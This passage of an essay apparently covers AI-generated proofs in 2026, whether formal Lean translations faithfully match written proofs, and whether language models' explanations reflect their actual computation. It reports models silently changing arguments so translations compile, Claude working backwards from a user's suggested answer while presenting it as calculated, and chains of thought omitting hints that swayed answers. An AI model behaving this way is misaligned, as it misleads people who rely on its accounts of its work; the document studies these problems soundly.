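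Naskręcki's atlas divides the argument into 14 components, links 107 definitions and theorems to the Lean source, and identifies two implications that the kernel has checked separately. The final theorems depend on about 1.48 million declarations (the kernel's units of definition and proof), so the atlas covers roughly one in 14,000. This may be enough for an outline, because most of the other declarations belong to the background theories, but the atlas omits almost all of the difficult step, which readers would have to follow in the code.

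Rubinstein's guide goes further into that step. He wrote it with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, restricted it to the zeta function, and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The first version had 164 pages and appeared the day after the release. The second, a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates for Dirichlet characters (the periodic functions used to build Dirichlet L-functions). It proves the two estimates from published theorems but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and lists what remains to be written.

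The guide states each of the thirteen hypotheses in classical terms that a number theorist can examine, so a reader would know much more exactly what the difficult step requires. It also shows how the construction works in the simplest case, which involves a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate. But the hypotheses need their own support, because they could be false even if they imply the Riemann hypothesis and it is true. The kernel's check applies to them only if they correctly restate results in the Lean code, and somebody has to confirm that for each one. *The Riemann Handbook*, by tamnd, attempts a full-length account, setting out a Lean version of the proof as ordinary mathematics.

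*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* maps the proof's files as rectangles, which readers can enlarge, colour by field of mathematics, and open to see the code. The map shows how much space each subject takes up and which files import which. The longest chain of imports has length 203. A tree of summaries for a proof of this size would need only about twelve levels, so a reader who follows one route down it could easily miss dependencies that run through hundreds of files.

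A program assigns the map's field labels from the names each file uses, and its labels match a language model's reading of the file about half the time. If every file belonged to exactly one field, at least one of the two would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so their error rates would add up to at least 50%. Real files often belong to several fields, so the comparison is a little unfair. But naming a file's subject is much easier than summarising its argument, and the earlier estimate for a tree of summaries assumed that 99% of them were right. A language model also labelled 746 directories from a digest of the names in each, and the map's creator advises readers to treat those labels as a guide and not a census.

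Someone who used all three guides could state the plan, break its hardest step into thirteen parts and find roughly where the relevant code is. They could reconstruct the high-level argument but not the intermediate steps.

### Accepting the proof before understanding it

On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The first, about the equations of an idealised fluid, had a readable proof. The second, about the equations of a real fluid, had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear but which still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

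Alpöge can probably explain why he and Claude tried their approach, because he steered the work for months and recognised the analogy behind it. He may be less helpful with the details, since he has said that he has little mastery of some of the theory and that Claude was the expert in those parts. He also said on X that most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

The earlier cases suggested that people understand a machine's proof faster when they already know its ingredients. Number theorists know many of the ingredients of this proof, but hardly anyone knows all of them. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling its ideas will take years. A specialist in theta lifts can treat that part of the proof as a few familiar chunks but may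 still have to learn the part about Iwasawa theory from the beginning.

Some experts had made progress in understanding the proof by the start of December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a lecture that the number theorist Jack Thorne gave to hundreds of mathematicians at Cambridge on 1 December, eleven days after the proof was released. A lecturer can explain a proof's strategy well without having followed every step, so the lecture is better evidence that experts understand the plan than that they could reconstruct the proof.

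Many mathematicians are content to accept the theorem in the meantime. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it and looked forward to work explaining its ideas. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics.

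In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the 2026 result a proof. They think a proof must be intelligible to people, so that mathematicians can share it and learn from its ideas. They also think proofs have a special status because they give people reasons for belief that do not depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Even a flawless formal proof in Lean would fail their test if people could not grasp why it works.

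The release meets part of that condition. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it without taking the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or the Lean community. They still have to trust a program and a computer that few of them will have examined, and the result doesn't explain why the zeros lie on the line. De Toffoli and Duede are right that running a checker differs from following an argument, but it also differs from relying on testimony. Their account of what makes proof special leaves little room for a check that people can repeat independently without understanding the proof.

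A readable argument can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems in it, which they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians could share and discuss Masullo's draft, but they had no kernel to check whether it was correct.

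Much of this dispute is about when to use the word "proof", and the answer could change as mathematicians work through the proof. If number theorists turn Sernau's readable edition into a paper they can follow and teach, the Riemann hypothesis will have a proof that meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard. That proof may not be the one Alpöge released, because Sernau and Claude replaced some of the arguments.

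## Does an AI's written account of a formal proof match the proof?

A paper about a machine-checked proof can contain different arguments from the proof. Most readers will learn from the paper, but the kernel checks only the formal proof, and AI increasingly writes both. Anyone can compare the two, though doing so is slow.

OpenAI released a written proof and a formal version in Lean on 8 September 2026. The theorem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time when a smooth external force acts on it. This settles two of the four versions in the official description of the problem. An internal OpenAI model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, found the argument 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6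 Astra, produced the Lean version in a further 17 hours. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say it doesn't show whether the argument in OpenAI's paper is right. The paper is about autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language.

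### Two small proofs that changed in translation

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and calls both factors non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where both factors are non-negative when x is at least −1. When a user asked for the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the original argument was sound.

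In the other example, the written proof is correct but uses a different argument from GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof. Both prove that if A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, then the trace of A², the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal, is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that A is zero off the diagonal. The diagonal entries of A² are then squares, so their sum cannot be negative. The Lean proof doesn't change coordinates. It computes the trace by multiplying each entry of A by its mirror image across the diagonal and adding the products, which are all squares because A is symmetric. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof gets a trace of 10 from 3² + (−1)², and the Lean proof gets it from 1² + 2² + 2² + 1².

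The replacement is arguably the better proof, because it doesn't need the theorem that such a change of coordinates exists. But a student couldn't learn from Lean's result whether they had used that theorem correctly.

Lean cannot detect either change. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. If the only test of a translation is whether it compiles, an AI can keep revising it until the kernel accepts a version. When the written proof is wrong, the AI can pass that test only by departing from the written proof.

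### What changed in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. One is in a lemma about functions on a torus, the surface of a ring. The lemma is about solving for a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is a known function F. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using F and its derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

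Both numbers come from splitting F into waves of different frequencies. Each derivative multiplies a wave by roughly its frequency, so m derivatives multiply it by roughly the frequency to the power m. Solving for φ involves dividing by numbers that can be nearly as small as 1 over the frequency, which adds one more power. After allowing for these factors, the sizes of the waves must still shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The paper uses a rate of the frequency to the power −3, which gives m + 1 + 3, and the Lean proof uses the power −4, which gives m + 1 + 4.

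The power −3 is enough because, on a torus, roughly r waves have a frequency near r, and the numbers r × r⁻³ have a finite sum. The paper's bound therefore looks right, but the kernel checked only a weaker one. This doesn't affect the theorem, because F is smooth (it has derivatives of every order) and the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker bound.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. One step bounds an effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball. In the paper, the bound depends on how large the difference between the two velocities is. In Lean, it also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The paper shows that steepness limits size, but replacing the Lean bound with the paper's would require showing that size limits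 steepness.

The arguments also differ here. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that connect the pressure to the velocities. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about them and adds an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative, which brings steepness into the argument. The model may have taken this route because the route needed less background material in Lean. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

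Bastounis and colleagues describe checking such passages by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, but when they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma on the torus, it found the extra derivative in 3 minutes 24 seconds and traced it to the exponent responsible. The prompt helped by naming the lemma and mentioning their concern that the translation was unfaithful. They don't report how often the model finds a mismatch where there is none. Still, GPT-6 Astra had also produced the Lean version, so a model can apparently recognise its own departures from a text when asked about them.

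Bastounis and colleagues have established that the paper misdescribes the checked proof in at least two places. They don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and two mismatches don't give an error rate for the whole paper. They expect others to find more, including in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The mismatches matter to anyone who wants to adapt the proof, because a mathematician who relied on four extra derivatives would be relying on the paper alone.

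OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It could answer that it never offered the Lean code as a check on the written argument. In its description of *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the code, OpenAI lists only the final theorems. But it also promises formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers. The lemma on the torus is a result presented in the paper, so many readers would assume that the promise covers it.

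Liu describes the objection as a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but Bastounis and colleagues' complaint is about the argument that leads to the statement. Summaries written by people can also depart from their sources.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem and conclude from it that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial if N exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and r is undefined. On their account, a faithful translator must then refuse to translate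 the remark.

An AI that aims only to satisfy the kernel can miss the problem. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that the author failed to define.

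No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Deciding whether equations of this kind have solutions is just as hard. Suppose an oracle could answer that question for any given n. Asking it about n = 0, 1, 2 and so on would find N if N exists, but the search would never end if it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no other way of using the oracle always determines whether N exists either. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists", they construct versions that remain unsolvable with stronger and stronger oracles, without limit.

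The theorem concerns a program that has to be right about every polynomial, so it implies little about any particular paper, just as programmers can see that most of their programs stop despite the halting problem. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and an AI can translate that proof along with the rest. If an author has skipped that proof, the AI could add "if N exists" to the Lean statement, which would expose the assumption without deciding whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues exclude this option by requiring either a faithful translation or a refusal. Human translators would also fail this test, unless people can solve problems that no program can.

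Neither of the Navier–Stokes mismatches involves a question that computers cannot answer. One concerns whether an exponent is 3 or 4, which a model settled within minutes. The mismatches more likely come from accepting any translation that compiles, a practice that Bastounis and colleagues also blame and that developers can change.

### How often models depart from the text

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to written solutions of competition and textbook problems. Each edit changed one number or symbol or deleted the reason for one step. Seven models then translated the edited texts into Lean. A faithful translation would keep the edit, even if the edit made the proof wrong.

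Most translations did not keep the edit. When the edit changed a number or symbol, five of the models kept it only 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, two systems built to translate proofs, kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. One edited proof included an instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 2² instead. These percentages count only translations that contained either the edit or the original.

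The test was hard for these models. Four of the seven are small theorem provers trained to prove statements rather than translate proofs, and the prompts asked for code that compiles, which encourages repairs. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is no longer current, but the newer GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of repair to the cubic polynomial.

Repairs matter because errors seem to be common in AI-written proofs. Liu reports that OpenAI released a set of manuscripts in October 2026, withdrew three within days because of a sign error, and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent suggests possible errors and another tests them, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. Liu helped to develop OSVerify, so an independent count would be useful.

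Models also mistranslate statements, which is more serious because the kernel may then certify the wrong theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on certain sets has a maximum, meaning that its value at some single point x is at least as large as its value at every point y. Reversing the order of "some x" and "every y" gives the claim that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as large. Lean accepts this claim, but it is trivial because x can be y itself. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of the translated statements had changed in meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) compared the share of an AI agent's statements that compiled with the share that also passed a test of meaning. The gap was 29.5 percentage points, and human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of those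 points were real errors.

Other AIs don't always catch errors in a translation. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AIs. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised and could not find one without a fatal error.

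Stricter rules can keep a translation close to its source. *AIProver* (2026) instructs an AI to use induction where the written proof does, to split into the same cases and not to substitute another argument. Mao and colleagues go further with Pistis, which they applied to 92 propositions in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. It divides a proof into pieces that each make one assertion. The assertions must appear in Lean in the same order, and any proposition that Euclid cites must appear before the step that uses it. Human experts check the meaning of each piece, and scripts check most of the rest.

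Because Pistis cannot switch to another proof without notice, it gets stuck where the text is faulty. Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps, including two wrong citations. In one, a modern edition cited a proposition about bisecting an angle to justify bisecting a line. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof that had wrongly declared an angle to be a right angle. In a blind comparison with an earlier Lean version of Euclid, reviewers thought Pistis represented the textbook better 73% of the time. Mao and colleagues argue that perfect faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the written one leaves. So far they have tested the method only on Euclid's geometry, and people must still judge the meaning of each sentence.

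### From Lean into prose, and from code into answers

Someone who wants to understand a machine's proof needs it translated from Lean into prose. This should be easier in one way than translating prose into Lean, because a Lean proof is complete and exact, so the AI has no ambiguity to resolve. However, no kernel checks the resulting prose. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation needs its own check for faithfulness.

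Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, had GPT-4.1-mini describe 1,242 steps from 38 Lean proofs. For each kind of step, they wrote a template for the model to fill in, such as "By using [theorems], [the old goal] becomes [the new goal]". The first author graded the descriptions by hand. The templates raised the share of correct descriptions from about half to more than 80%, but they also increased the number that contained false information.

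The system then combines the descriptions into summaries, working up through the proof's intermediate goals. If each summary on a path of twelve were right 80% of the time, all twelve would be right about 7% of the time. That estimate is pessimistic for current systems, because GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the faults the graders counted included descriptions that were just vague or wordy.

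*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes translating proofs by fixed rules that cover the whole formal language. An AI would look for proofs, a proof assistant would check them, and the rules would turn the results into ordinary mathematical language. These rules cannot add a step that isn't in the proof, but they also cannot distinguish the steps a reader needs from those a reader can do without, so by themselves they would turn a 76,000-line proof into a very long book.

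For programs, the closest recent measurement tests answers to questions rather than summaries. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) used detailed marking schemes to grade 20 models' answers to 15 questions from programmers' discussions of real projects. The best three models scored between 67% and 70%, but no model answered more than two questions completely correctly in every trial. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained false statements. The leading models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better, and 15 questions are too few to measure a general error rate.

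One question, about two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ table, shows how an answer can be plausible but unfaithful. The two ways generally behave differently when the entry is missing, but this program never looks up a missing entry. An answer that treats missing entries as an important concern here loses two of its seven marks. Its description of C++ is correct, so a reader who knew the language but not the project would probably find it convincing.

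### Accurate sentences with the wrong emphasis

A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and passes quickly over the most interesting and novel parts, or even obscures them. He also finds that it tends not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. This is one mathematician's judgement rather than a measurement, but if a summary gives the new idea only half a sentence, readers may not notice that it is important.

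Tao thinks better writing could make this worse. People who write up a proof leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and values it because readers can see from it where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. An AI that polishes every passage equally removes these signs along with the typos and clumsy phrasing, so the text is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

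A Lean proof contains few such signs for an AI to pass on. A long stretch of code may contain a difficult new idea, or it may only prove a standard theorem that Mathlib lacked. More than nine tenths of the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is background, so a summary that gave each part space in proportion to its length would be mostly background too. To write a better one, an AI has to judge which parts a specialist would find new, and neither the kernel nor a line-by-line comparison with the code can check that judgement.

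## When asked how it reached an answer, does a model say what it did?

Readers can check an AI's summary of a proof against the code, but not its account of how it found the proof. Some earlier AI programs did not have this problem. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built one that always explained its conclusions accurately, though it left out a great deal.

### A program that printed its own rules

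MYCIN was a medical program that identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended drugs. It applied if-then rules that its developers had collected from medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how users could question it. In their example, MYCIN prompts the user to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, then displays the rule it is trying to apply, with three conditions it has already established and one it has not. A second WHY displays the larger goal, identifying the organism. If the user types HOW and the number of a condition, MYCIN names the rule that established it, or prints "You said so" if the user supplied the fact.

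MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and, when a rule failed, the condition that stopped it. Fixed templates turned the rules into English. These were the same rules that had produced the diagnosis, so the explanation was faithful by construction, and anyone could inspect the rules themselves.

Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanations worked less well for teaching medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Students need to know this to judge whether a dangerous infection justifies the risk. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in April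 1975 about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand.

MYCIN could not explain its strategy either. When several rules were relevant to the same question, it tried them in the order the developers had entered them. If a student asked why it had considered one disease before another, the true answer was often that the developers had entered one rule before the other. The order of the conditions within a rule did reflect an expert's judgement, but the program contained no record of that judgement.

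MYCIN's explanations were faithful but often unhelpful, and experts could not always supply what was missing. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. Some familiar explanations were also wrong. Medical students learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

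### People who give the wrong reasons

People can't inspect the rules that produce their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

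In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box, which may well have been true but doesn't explain the doubling.

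Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a likely cause of their behaviour instead of observing the real one. If so, an outsider should be able to produce the same account. In experiments they cited, people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, but denied that this had influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

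More recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In one, people made 100 choices, each between two homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did.

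*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking experiment, because it tested whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself. This would help to reconcile the results, since people may be good at reporting what they deliberately weighed but not influences they never noticed. Someone choosing a home probably thinks about its size, but nobody in the shop decided to favour stockings on the right.

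### Why a model's account can differ from its computation

MYCIN's developers knew its rules because they had put them there. People specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If a user asks how it reached an answer, its reply is another prediction, based on the conversation so far. No record like MYCIN's forces the reply to match the earlier computation. Because the training data includes vast numbers of human explanations, the model can give a good explanation of how to solve a familiar problem whether or not it solved the problem that way.

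*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) says that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, which is probably too strong. Most language models are transformers, which can use intermediate results from earlier words when computing a new one. Some information about how the model reached its answer may therefore be available when it writes the explanation. But ordinary training does little to make the model use that information if a standard textbook explanation is an equally good prediction.

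Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, using a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together the two results determine the answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

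Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from what people write, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Both methods produce 95, so the answer doesn't reveal the mismatch. The component for 6 and 9 also helps the model predict, in a list of references, that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995, since 36 + 1959 = 1995. Someone who believed the account about carrying would have no reason to expect this.

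Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is part of the computation, because the model uses it as input for what it writes next, but it may still misdescribe how the model arrived at each step. In one test, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude gave 0.8 as the cosine, as though it had calculated it, but the researchers' tracing indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude did calculate the root. When the researchers suggested different answers, the supposed cosine changed to match, but the square root did not.

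The same model can evidently write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another, and the two can look equally careful. But these are only a few examples, and the researchers chose them with a good idea of what they would find. Their method also shows only part of the model's computation.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a larger test of models' explanations, giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). Such biases lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave reasons why the wrong answer was correct.

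Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The models answered each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was (A). When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

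Both tests covered only cases where something irrelevant had changed the answer, and a good explanation would not normally mention such a thing. The percentages therefore don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in general. The tests also become less informative as models improve, because researchers have nothing to measure when the hint doesn't change the answer. In late 2025, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

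### Explanations that help to predict a model's answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote that statement and propose a test that does not depend on tricking the model. The test measures simulatability, or how well someone who has read a system's explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

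The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Most of the comparison cases came from real data, whereas almost all earlier tests had used artificial changes to the input. Five models acted as predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The predictors were often right without an explanation, which limited the possible gain, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated the share of that possible gain each model's explanations achieved. This normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so even with the most useful explanations, nearly two thirds of the errors remained. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, the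 researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, which worked on some of the mathematical results of 2026. It is hard to guess how the newer models would do, because explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial models.

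Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also continue if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

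Most of the misleading explanations do not look like a model concealing a bias, although this one does. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. Averaged over all the models, explanations helped most with diabetes (a normalised gain of 42.8%) and least with the moral dilemmas (6.0%).

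### How much of this is self-knowledge?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The outside model had only the question and the answer to work from. The table shows the normalised gains, and its last column gives the gain from the outside explanation divided by the gain from the model's own.

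| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from an outsider's explanations | Outsider's gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe its own internal states better than outside observers can. Some of the advantage could come from the model rereading its chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, also had a small advantage.

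The advantage is modest, however. An outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so these explanations seem to be useful mostly because of general knowledge about how a model would decide such a question. The rest of the benefit could arise without a model observing its own computation. A model trained on texts that stress age as a cause of heart disease may both rely on age and mention it because the same texts shaped its decisions and its explanations. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage compared with Morris and colleagues' human observers, who had seen every choice that a person made. An outside model might do as well as the first model if it could study a hundred of the first model's answers.

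### Reports that follow the wording

Models also describe their current state, for example as uncertain or stuck. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the surrounding language changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, for a new reason each time. With each action, they described their state in words and rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as output and does not assume that the models feel anything.

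In some runs the models could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and resetting their internal state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. In one case, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had much less effect.

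The tool's description mattered more than its message. When Szeider kept the description but made the message neutral, the ratings fell by 1.29 points, about as much as before. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, and Opus 4.5 responded by never using the tool.

Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test, but the evidence that GPT-5.1 fails is weak. Its ratings fell by only 0.38 points, and the difference from the neutral tool could be due to chance. It also had little room to improve, since its average rating before it used the tool was about 2.

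The models may have given lower ratings because these suited a story about relief, with no change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, and they reported that change accurately, as patients may truthfully report less pain after taking a sugar pill. Szeider points out that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task. An AI's report that it feels confident about a proof could be unreliable in the same way.

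### How the positive and negative results can both hold

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. Using Claude's account of carrying the 1, a person can correctly predict every sum that Claude gets right. The experiments by Mayne and colleagues show that explanations contain information about which facts affect a decision, but the explanations can still be wrong about the steps in between. Szeider did not ask for reasons, so the unreliable ratings of strain don't show that a model's reasons for an answer are unreliable.

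The experiments also differ in the kind of influence the model had to report. A patient's age and blood pressure are obvious things to mention in a diagnosis, but a professor's remark is a poor reason for an answer. Models, like people, may report an influence more accurately when it belongs in a good explanation. The comparison with people is loose because nobody knows whether a model notices an influence the way a person does. The moral dilemma fits this account, but the finding that sex and race did not make explanations of income predictions more misleading fits it less well.

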